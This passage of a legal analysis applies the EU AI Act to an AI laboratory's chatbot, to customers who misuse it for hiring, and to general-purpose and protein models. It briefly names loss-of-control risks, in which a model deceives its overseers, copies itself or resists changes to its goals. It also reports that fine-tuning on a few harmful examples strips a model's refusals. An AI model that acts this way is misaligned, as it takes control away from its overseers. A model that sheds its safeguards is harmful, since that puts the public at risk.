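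For the laboratory, the same ranking may be misuse as defined in Article 3(13). The two descriptions are compatible, because one concerns the laboratory's purpose and the other the customer's. But calling it misuse has little effect on the laboratory, because the duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse is in Article 9, which covers only high-risk systems. If the chatbot is not high-risk, the laboratory has no duty under that article to consider that managers will paste in CVs, however predictable this is.

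In a footnote to paragraph 14, the Commission announced separate guidelines on Article 25 with more detail on when each situation arises. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, described them in June as still in development. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a copy of the Commission's list of forthcoming documents, has separate entries for responsibilities along the value chain and for substantial modification, so points (b) and (c) may be covered in different documents. The classification guidelines were still a draft in September 2026, when BSA published a second paper asking for changes to them. Until the Commission adopts final texts, the warehouse company has mainly the wording of Article 25 and a non-binding draft to guide it.

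### The laboratory's duty to help, and how it can avoid it

If the warehouse company is the provider, it has the same duties as the maker of the CV tool, including risk management, testing, documentation and registration. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies).

The company would struggle to meet these duties alone. It can paste in test CVs and compare the results for men and women, as the software company did with its own tool, but it cannot inspect the training data or correct a bias in the model. If the laboratory replaces the model, the company's test results may no longer hold, and the company may not know that the model has changed.

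Under Article 25(2), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), when a customer becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". For a chatbot with millions of users, this presumably means the chatbot as the warehouse company uses it, so the laboratory remains the provider for everyone else. The laboratory must then cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information, along with the technical access and other help that the new provider can reasonably expect, particularly for the conformity assessment. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and intellectual property, so the laboratory would not have to hand over everything it knows about the model.

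The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception cancels all of Article 25(2), including the sentence under which the laboratory stops being the provider. Recital 86 suggests that the exception removes only the duty to cooperate, because it mentions an express exclusion only in connection with that duty. The exception also ends with the statement that such a provider need not hand over documentation, which would be odd if the exception made the provider responsible again. The narrower reading is therefore better, though the practical difference is small, since a laboratory whose chatbot was never high-risk had no high-risk duties to keep.

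The exception is reasonable from the laboratory's point of view, because it should not have to help a customer who ignores its ban on a use. But it makes the warehouse company's already difficult task close to impossible, because the company has a provider's duties without the information it needs to perform them. In practice, Article 25 then works much like a ban on screening applicants with that chatbot. It only has this effect if the employer knows about the rule, and a manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to have read it.

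A laboratory therefore has a good reason to exclude high-risk uses even without the Commission's guidelines. One clear sentence excluding them removes its duty to help, and it can still sell subscriptions to employers.

### What counts as limiting a general purpose

Paragraphs 10 to 13 of the European Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, address the earlier question of whether the laboratory's own purpose already includes recruitment. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously. If they intend it for several contexts, they should describe each one so that an authority can tell whether any is high-risk.

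Under paragraph 12, the disputed one, a provider's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses, "in particular" where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For a text-only chatbot, ranking applicants and grading essays are clearly feasible, but identifying people at a distance from camera footage, another Annex III use, is not.

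The Commission adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the materials named in Article 3(12). This gives contractual limits some weight, as long as the provider does not promote the banned use elsewhere. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

Some existing policies might not pass this test. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. That is a sensible safeguard, but it still allows applicant screening with human review, which is a high-risk use. A manager who reads the ranking before she sends the invitations has arguably complied. A provider that wants to exclude recruitment would have to forbid evaluating applicants at all and keep its website consistent with that ban.

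The laboratory could still sell the chatbot to HR departments. It could advertise tasks that the Commission considers exempt, such as putting CV information into a searchable database, and say in the same place that customers may not use the chatbot to score, rank or shortlist people. An advertisement that promised only to "speed up hiring" would be riskier, because a reader could reasonably take that to include screening.

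Paragraph 13 leaves the first decision with the provider, supervised by the authorities. A provider that is unsure may ask them or the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The Commission would judge the provider's materials, not how many employers use the chatbot to screen applicants. In American device law, by contrast, a company's knowledge of how its customers use a product can count as evidence. The Council's 2022 good-faith exemption also differed, because a provider lost it if it had reason to expect misuse.

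### Three versions of the case

The manager does exactly the same thing in each of the following cases. Only the laboratory's statements differ.

| What the laboratory says | Provider under the Commission's draft | Provider under BSA's reading | Must the laboratory help the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For any task at work", with no limits | The laboratory | The employer | Under the draft, the laboratory has the full high-risk duties itself; under BSA's reading, it must cooperate |
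| The terms exclude recruitment, but a sales example shows the chatbot ranking CVs | The laboratory | Probably the laboratory, because it promotes the use | It has the full high-risk duties itself |
| All materials exclude recruitment, and the employer does it anyway | The employer, if its use changes the purpose | The employer | No |

In the first case, the employer would be a deployer under the draft, with the same duties as an employer that uses the CV tool. The laboratory would have to meet the high-risk requirements for recruitment and for every other Annex III use that its general description covers. Few laboratories would accept that when they could avoid it by consistently excluding those uses, so the first case would probably become rare if the Commission kept paragraph 12.

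The first case is complicated because Article 25(1)(c) covers a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and the Act does not specify by whom. If the laboratory wrongly decided that its chatbot was not high-risk, the employer might seem to meet point (c) even though the Commission would classify the chatbot as high-risk. An authority should read the phrase as referring to the correct classification. Otherwise, the laboratory could pass its duties to its customers by misclassifying its chatbot.

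The second case is the easiest to decide. Article 3(12) expressly includes promotional and sales materials among the sources that determine intended purpose, so a provider that shows its chatbot ranking CVs in those materials has specified that use, even if it excludes the use elsewhere. The Commission doesn't need paragraph 12 to reach this result. An exclusion that contradicts the provider's own marketing would probably not count as "clearly specified" under Article 25(2) either.

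In the third case, the draft and BSA's reading agree. Once the employer is the provider, a national authority would replace the AI Office as supervisor of the system that ranks the applicants, even though the AI Office is best placed to examine the model.

### Has the Commission replaced purpose with capability?

BSA's second paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), makes the broadest objection, arguing that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. If providers must nevertheless prevent all such uses, a chatbot becomes high-risk because of what it can do rather than its intended purpose. In its July reply, BSA warned that the draft would effectively eliminate the category of general-purpose systems.

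Under paragraph 12, a provider has to limit or exclude high-risk uses in its materials. The Commission does not say that the provider must make those uses technically impossible, and BSA is right that no filter would catch every manager who asks about applicants. If two companies offered identical chatbots built on the same model and only one left its chatbot's purpose open, only that chatbot would be in the high-risk class, whereas a true capability test would treat both alike.

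The definitions in the Act strengthen the objection. Article 3(12) requires the provider to have specified the use, and a provider that writes nothing about recruitment has not obviously done so. The Act reserves reasonable foreseeability for misuse, in Article 3(13), and misuse becomes relevant only once a system is already high-risk. The Commission's draft instead uses the foreseeability of a high-risk use to decide whether the system is high-risk, which applies the test earlier than the legislators did.

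The Act's history supports the same conclusion. The legislators dropped the Council's 2022 rule that equated intended purpose with possible use. More recently, they included a test that does not require intent in the new ban on sexual images. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can break this ban without intending such images if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and there are no adequate safeguards. The 2026 amendment also changed the rules for high-risk products in Article 6, but added no comparable test for the uses in Annex III.

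The Commission still has a respectable argument from the wording of Article 3(12), because a general statement can specify what it includes. A manufacturer that sells a saw "for all metals" has specified steel. A laboratory that sells its chatbot "for every task in your personnel department" has likewise specified the ranking of applicants. The argument weakens as the statement becomes vaguer. "A helpful assistant for everyone" describes no context, and it is hard to find eight areas of high-risk use in it. A court might well accept paragraph 12 for a chatbot sold for all personnel tasks but reject it for one described only as a helpful assistant.

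BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses, but the deletion might not help its members. The preceding sentence, which does not mention feasibility, would still treat any broadly presented system without consistent limits as having high-risk purposes. The sentence BSA wants to remove at least suggests that the Commission would concentrate on uses that the system can support and that people are likely to attempt. BSA's argument really applies to the preceding sentence, which counts a provider's silence against the provider.

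BSA also wants authorities to consider contractual limits when they classify a system, and it wants examples of limits that are sufficient. Examples would be useful, because "consistently" is a vague standard for a company with thousands of web pages, and a single careless blog post should not outweigh a clear ban everywhere else. However, BSA would also keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class if the provider presented it as "not specifically developed/designed" for particular high-risk uses. That description would be true of almost any general chatbot, and it would hardly count as a limit because it doesn't prohibit the manager from using the chatbot for recruitment.

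#### Does Article 25 already decide the matter?

BSA's second main argument is that paragraph 12 is unnecessary because Article 25 already makes the customer responsible. The customer chose the high-risk use, a choice the laboratory may not control or even know about. BSA argues that having one identifiable provider serves regulators and users better, and that the Commission would split responsibility between two.

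This is largely correct about what happens once point (c) applies. Article 25(2) releases the original provider and leaves it with a duty to cooperate at most. But point (c) applies only if the chatbot was not already high-risk, which is the issue paragraph 12 addresses. If the laboratory's purpose already included recruitment, the manager used the chatbot as intended and changed nothing. Article 25 cannot show that the laboratory's purpose was narrow, because whether point (c) applies depends on what that purpose was.

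For the same reason, paragraph 12 doesn't normally result in two providers. Under that paragraph, the laboratory is the provider and the employer is a deployer, whereas under point (c) the employer replaces the laboratory as provider.

BSA also argues that a provider must classify its system before it goes on the market, when the laboratory can't yet know what its customers will do. The European Commission agrees about the timing in paragraph 78. But paragraph 12 can be applied on the day of release, because the laboratory's own descriptions exist by then. BSA's argument would be decisive only if later customer behaviour could change the laboratory's classification, which the Commission has not proposed for a chatbot.

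Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that a company that adapts a model should have duties. Their argument supports applying point (c) to a software company that builds a recruitment product. The argument is weaker for the warehouse company, which has adapted nothing and knows only about the job it is filling. The manager does decide whether the use is high-risk, as Helberger and Diakopoulos said of users in general, but someone who makes that decision in a minute may not be able to carry out a provider's duties.

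Neither company is therefore an ideal provider. The laboratory can test once, for all employers, how its chatbot ranks CVs in general, while each employer can check whether the ranking makes sense for its own vacancy. The Act divides the work in a similar way for products sold for recruitment, with duties for a provider and for a deployer. In the third case, the laboratory's exclusion removes the laboratory's part of this division, and both BSA and the Commission accept that result.

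Paragraph 12 may thus matter less than the dispute suggests. A laboratory can satisfy the Commission by writing consistent limits, which also frees it from the duty to help. The draft sets no minimum for enforcement, such as having the chatbot refuse to rank applicants or suspending customers who ignore the ban. A laboratory could therefore comply fully while thousands of employers went on pasting in CVs. For applicants, this is a more serious weakness than the one BSA fears, which is that the Commission is asking for too much.

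### Systems made of several parts or agents

The warehouse company might also connect several AI agents to its mailbox. One agent collects applications, a second copies qualifications into a table, a third uses the laboratory's model to compare each applicant with the job description, and a fourth sends invitations. Only the third clearly evaluates anyone. On its own, the second would probably qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

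Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft would treat the whole arrangement as one AI system if its combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The exemption for a single part would then not apply. The Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a product into modules that each look harmless. The rule also covers agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

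Paragraph 76 limits the rule. A procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. An agent that only confirms interview times would probably qualify. The second agent, which fills in the table, is harder to classify because the third agent relies on that table. If the second agent leaves out qualifications from foreign schools, the third agent's comparison will be wrong even if that agent works perfectly, which is a good reason to test the agents together.

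The Commission states the rule more broadly in paragraph 90. A system that meets a condition for exemption still counts as high-risk if it forms part of a complex system that materially influences a high-risk decision, *or* if it is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The second alternative does not repeat the requirement of a shared high-risk purpose, so read alone it would deny the exemption to any listed system that works with agents, however minor its task. Paragraph 90 refers back to paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons rather than complex systems. The Commission presumably meant paragraph 75, in which case the narrower condition should apply to both alternatives.

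BSA objects that these paragraphs would make the developer of a low-risk component responsible for what other companies build with it. For example, a firm might sell a program that turns CVs into tables, and a customer might later connect it to a ranking tool. BSA argues that the firm would then, contrary to Article 25, have high-risk duties because of a decision it neither made nor controlled.

In paragraph 75, the Commission says that the combined configuration is a single system, but it does not say who its provider is. Under Article 3(3), the provider is normally whoever develops the combined system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In this example, that is the warehouse company, and the maker of the table program is a supplier.

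BSA has better grounds for concern in paragraph 90, where the Commission writes that the component itself "will still be classified as high-risk". If so, the component's own provider would seem to have the duties. This is difficult to reconcile with paragraph 78, under which a provider classifies its system before marketing it. At that point, the maker of the table program could not have known about a ranking tool that a customer connected a year later.

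It also fits badly with Article 25(4), which requires a company that supplies an AI system, tool or component for use in a high-risk system to make a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. If every supplied component were itself high-risk, its supplier would have the full set of provider duties, and this lighter duty would be largely redundant.

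The objection is therefore sound where independent companies make the parts, but weak where one company divides its own product or a supplier markets a component for screening applicants, because in both cases the company knows the combined purpose from the start. The Commission could limit paragraph 90 to those two cases and still protect against circumvention.

BSA also complains that "genuinely separable" and "material influence" have no reliable boundary and could extend to an entire business process. The complaint has some force, since almost anything that happens before an interview can influence who gets one. In its July reply, BSA proposed that standard tools for summarising documents should never count as having material influence. That rule would be clear, but too generous for recruitment. If the second agent reduced each CV to three lines and the manager read only those, the choice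 of what to leave out could decide who was invited. A supplier can't tell from the word "summary" whether its tool will have that effect, because that depends on whether the manager still reads the CVs.

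## A frontier model: duties that follow from capability

A laboratory's duties for the model underlying its chatbot stay the same whatever it writes in its terms and sales material to keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class. Chapter V of the AI Act sets out these duties, which depend on the model's capability. Both the legislators and the European Commission estimate capability first from the amount of computation used in training.

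Suppose the laboratory plans a new language model with 500 billion parameters and will train it on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token:

6 × 500 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The laboratory will use the model in its own chatbot and sell access to other companies, including the maker of the CV tool.

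### When a model is general-purpose

The definition in Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" but gives no way to measure it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion, which treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The laboratory's model took 300 times that much compute to train. Like the draft high-risk guidelines, these guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

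The Commission based the figure on the compute typically used to train models with about a billion parameters, the size given in recital 98. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's eight reference models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its consultation but raised it because several of the small models behind that proposal came from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. The higher threshold still covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

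The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality. It chose computation because this measure combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that a developer can estimate. It added the condition about language because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission believes no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

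The compute threshold has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, which settles a case the Council's 2022 definition left doubtful. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather are also excluded. Exceptionally, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

### The presumption of systemic risk

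A general-purpose model falls into the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 51(2) presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the negotiators agreed on in December 2023. The laboratory's model will be trained with three times that much compute.

Developers plan and reserve their computing resources in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the laboratory must notify the Commission within two weeks. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so a developer that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP could end up above the threshold, at almost 1.2 × 10^25. It therefore has to keep monitoring the total during and after training.

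The compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of training data that is not publicly accessible, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. If the laboratory distils its own model, the small version may legally count as part of the same model, because the Commission treats everything the original provider does after the main training run as part of one lifecycle. This does not apply to an outside company that distils the model. Its copy might have much of the original's ability but use too little compute for the presumption to apply. The copy would still be in the stricter class if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, but without the presumption, its developer would have no duty to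 notify anyone.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52(2) by using benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Since the Commission does not regard "most advanced" as a fixed level, rebuttal should become easier as a design ages. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP may be well behind the leaders when it reaches the market.

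The Commission will not remove a model from the class because it has safeguards. Even if the laboratory's model refuses all requests about weapons, it still poses the risk that made the refusals necessary, and the laboratory must keep assessing that risk. The Commission takes a similar view of the CV tool, which stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to the stricter class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment from six months after designation, but only with new reasons.

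### What the laboratory owes its customers and the public

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the basic duties in Article 53. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and give documentation to the companies that build on its model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers must supply the documentation for these companies without waiting for a request. It covers the model's architecture, what customers need to integrate it, the type and origin of its training data, its intended tasks and its acceptable-use policy. The rules on models therefore treat a stated purpose only as information that the provider must supply.

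The maker of the CV tool can use these documents for its own risk management under Article 9, but they will probably contain less information than it wants. For example, a description of where the training data came from does not show whether the model marks down foreign degrees. The documents are supposed to let customers understand the model's limitations, so the company could argue that they should include any weakness the laboratory already knows about. If the laboratory refuses to include it, the company can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2).

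Because its model is in the stricter class, the laboratory has four further duties under Article 55:

- **Evaluation:** testing the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- **Risk management:** assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level.
- **Incident reporting:** recording serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office without undue delay.
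- **Cybersecurity:** protecting the model and the hardware it runs on.

activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the second duty, which extends to risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models. The wording does not distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones. If someone uses the model to plan an attack with a pathogen, the terms of service will certainly have prohibited it, and the laboratory must assess the risk all the same. Unlike Article 9, Article 55 therefore needs no separate category for misuse.

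The laboratory places the model on the market when it first sells access in the EU or opens its chatbot there. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally can also count as placed on the market if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory outside Europe can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU market. If a customer then sells a product containing the model in the EU anyway, the customer becomes the model's provider and takes on duties it can hardly perform, as an employer does when it ignores a ban on ranking applicants.

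### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not explain how to assess a systemic risk. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns the article into a procedure. The independent experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that signs the chapter commits itself to writing, applying and updating a safety and security framework, which describes how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. The procedure runs as follows:

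1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. Analyse each of them, using model evaluations and other evidence, to judge how likely and how severe it is.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If it is not, add safeguards and repeat the process until it is.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories go through these steps for each major decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. The laboratory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as the maker of the CV tool does under Article 9. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) with a method for deciding when a risk becomes unacceptable.

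CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that a signatory must always assess. Two of them involve a model helping an attacker, either by making it easier to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or by enabling large-scale cyberattacks. In both, a human chooses the harmful purpose.

Loss of control is different because it needs no malicious user. The Code uses the term for the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives its overseers, copies itself or resists changes to its goals. Product-safety law has no close equivalent, since a machine such as a press can malfunction but will not resist being switched off. The intended-purpose test is of little use here because the danger is that the model will pursue something neither its provider nor its user intended.

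Harmful manipulation, the fourth risk, covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. A campaign that used the model to hold tailored conversations with a million voters would be a clear example. An accidental slant in ordinary answers fits the description less well because it is not strategic.

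Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The four named risks are a minimum.

#### Bringing uses and systems back in

The safety chapter states that it is relevant only to providers of models and not to AI systems. But under its principle of contextual assessment, signatories accept that they should consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture and software into which others may integrate the model and the computing resources available when it runs. The Code also has them look at a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do).

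The difference matters when a laboratory tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The bare model can only describe how to break into a network. The same model might succeed in breaking in if a program runs its code, returns the error messages and lets it try a thousand times. A laboratory that tested only the bare model would underestimate the risk, even though the law regulates only the model. In product law, reasonable foreseeability concerns how people will behave, but here it also concerns what other developers will build.

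#### The weight of the Code

A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission will focus on whether the company keeps its commitments. The Commission may also count those commitments in the company's favour when setting a fine. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which only harmonised standards can do. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity in the EU by approving it through an implementing act. According to the amendment's recitals, formal approval was not strictly necessary for a document with such limited legal effect.

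Meta refused to sign the Code, PPC Land reported. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the law, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission measures every company against it to some extent.

The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk within their organisations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This should make it harder for a laboratory to leave a dangerous finding with a team that has no power to delay a release.

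### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

Another company may train the laboratory's finished model further and sell the result. In its model guidelines, the Commission treats this company as the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

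| Further training by another company | Compute | Share of original | New provider under the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens that teach the model to stop refusing | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.00001% | No |
| 1 billion tokens of personnel documents | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.01% | No |
| 3 trillion tokens of general text | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% | No |
| 4 trillion tokens of general text | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Yes |

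Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule applies only to outsiders. If the laboratory itself trains the model further, the result is still the same model, and the laboratory remains responsible for it.

The company in the last row must document its changes and the new training data, but does not have to describe the whole model again. Since the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The company must therefore notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

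A laboratory may keep its training compute secret. If the other company does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces it with the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the line drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company in the third row would then become a provider, although a company that had done exactly the same work with better information would not. (For models below the stricter class, the substitute is a third of 10^23.)

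The European Commission gives several reasons for the rule. A modification on that scale should change the model noticeably and will probably have used a lot of new data, which makes documentation worthwhile. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because the same amount of new data requires more compute on a larger model. The Commission also wants most developers to be free to adapt existing models without taking on a provider's obligations. It expects few companies to reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

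#### Removing safeguards

Although compute is a reasonable measure of how much a company has added to a model, it poorly reflects the removal of safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, and found that it would then comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The far larger effort in the first row of the table still falls short of the threshold by a factor of more than three million.

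A company that removes a model's refusals should become the provider under the Commission's general test, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself, but it does not under the indicative criterion. The model guidelines leave some room for the general test by requiring a case-by-case assessment. The Commission's answers to common questions leave less, since they say that a modifier becomes a provider "specifically" when it uses more than a third of the original compute. A company that had removed the safeguards would rely on that sentence. A court might well prefer the general test, which is closer to the purpose of Article 55, but this is uncertain.

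If the fine-tuner is not the provider, the laboratory is still the provider of the original model, and its duties cover much of the problem. The Commission argues that duties should shift after a large modification because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the resulting change in risk. It follows that the original provider should normally foresee small modifications. Removing refusals is among the most predictable modifications of a published model, so the laboratory should include it in its risk assessment before release.

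How much the laboratory can do depends on how it supplies the model. If customers fine-tune the model on the laboratory's servers, the laboratory can screen their data and test the results. The laboratory, rather than the customer, may also count as the modifier, because the Commission looks at who controls the model's weights, the parameters set in training. If the laboratory publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so it can only act before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by deciding not to publish. Someone who strips the safeguards and passes the model on may have no duty under Chapter V, though criminal law may apply.

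### Ordinary harms below the threshold

A second laboratory trains a general language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the amount that triggers the presumption. Companies build cheap chatbots on it, and some of these give confident but false answers about medicines or benefits. Unless the Commission designates the model, its provider has only the basic duties under Article 53, which include documenting the model but not testing for false answers or reducing them.

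If the second laboratory releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it has even fewer duties. It can skip the technical documentation and the information for customers, and must only keep a copyright policy and publish its summary of training data. The Commission reasons that an open release already shows others how the model works. This is partly true, but published weights do not show how often a chatbot is wrong about medicines.

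Hacker, Engel and Mauer's argument for regulating applications supports stopping here, and it works for a product with a high-risk purpose. But a cheap general chatbot has no such purpose if its provider has excluded high-risk uses. Neither that provider nor the model's provider would then have a duty under the Act to reduce the errors.

Designation might help if the model became popular enough, because the number of registered users is one of the criteria in Annex XIII. But the duties in Article 55 cover only systemic risks, not every harm a designated model might cause, and wrong answers about medicines are, if anything, more common in weak models.

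### A protein model outside the definition

Some models may be dangerous without being general. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of models that design proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to look for vaccines and treatments, but Qureshi and colleagues fear that it could also help someone design a biological weapon. The smallest version is free to download.

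They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from the first intention to the release of the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that they based this judgement on the model's documentation, not on an experiment. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid detection. Other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. The case for regulating ESM3 therefore rests on a plausible but unmeasured risk.

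Even if the risk is real, the Act seems not to cover it. The Commission can designate a model for systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose, and Qureshi and colleagues find arguments for and against treating ESM3 as general-purpose. ESM3 has at least 1.4 billion parameters, which satisfies recital 98, and it does several tasks with proteins. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. But recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its examples, and the Commission's criterion requires a model to produce language, or images or video from text. ESM3 produces neither, and it closely resembles the "physical systems" models that the Commission lists as out of scope.

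Correcting one of the paper's figures widens the gap. Qureshi and colleagues put the smallest version's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the general-purpose threshold. The rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for its 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. Reaching the higher figure would have required training it on the same data about 165 times. The figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through a filtered online service. The small version, which anyone can download, would then fail the Commission's criterion on compute as well as on language.

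Article 2(6) of the Act may be another obstacle, because it exempts models that serve only scientific research and development. Some versions of ESM3 have commercial licences, which weakens the case for applying the exemption but does not clearly rule it out.

The Commission's reading of "general-purpose" is hard to fault. A model that works only with proteins is specialised, however many things it can do with them. The difficulty comes from the Act, which applies its rules about danger only to models with a broad range of uses. Breadth was a good reason to give chatbots separate rules, since nobody could list their uses in advance, but it is a poor guide to whether a specialised tool can help build a weapon.

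Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. The Commission could interpret generality more broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines to include models that are general within one field. The revision would be quick, but it might cover harmless weather models that do many meteorological tasks. An amendment to Article 51 could instead allow the Commission to designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take years but would address the problem directly. Export controls and the proposed European Biotech Act are further possibilities. For now, Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation together with revised guidelines.

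### Safeguards that belong to the system

Many of a chatbot's protections are outside its model. The laboratory may train the model to refuse some requests, but a separate filter can block others before they reach it. Other programs may check the model's answers or flag suspicious accounts.

This causes little trouble for the laboratory's own chatbot, because the laboratory controls every part and can count the filters among its measures under Article 55. Under the Code, the laboratory should consider the surrounding system anyway. When it sells access over the internet, it can also run the filters on its own servers, so every customer's requests pass through them.

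The protection is weaker if a customer runs the model on its own hardware. Suppose a company licenses the model for a customer-service chatbot and leaves out the input filter because it slows the answers. The company has barely changed the model, so it is not the model's provider. Its chatbot has no high-risk purpose, so Article 9 does not apply. The transparency duties and the prohibitions still apply, but apart from the new ban on sexual images, they do not generally require a safety filter. The laboratory can require the filter in its licence, and it should have assessed the model on the assumption that some customers would ignore that term. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it has to build stronger protections into the model or stop supplying it in this form.

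The Act therefore gives the laboratory a strong duty to address systemic risks but only indirect control over the place where the last safeguard may have to operate. Machinery law addresses a similar problem by preferring safe design to guards that someone else can remove. Laboratories have less scope to follow that preference, because knowledge that helps a doctor treat an infection may also help an attacker spread one, and a filter can take account of the context of a request.

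### Supervising a model and the chatbot built on it

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from model providers and evaluate models itself. It made such a demand that year. It can also order safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough.

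The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a model from the same provider or group. This change also took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The European Union wanted more coherent supervision, but left some areas to national authorities that already specialise in them.

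| System built on the laboratory's model | Who supervises the system's provider |
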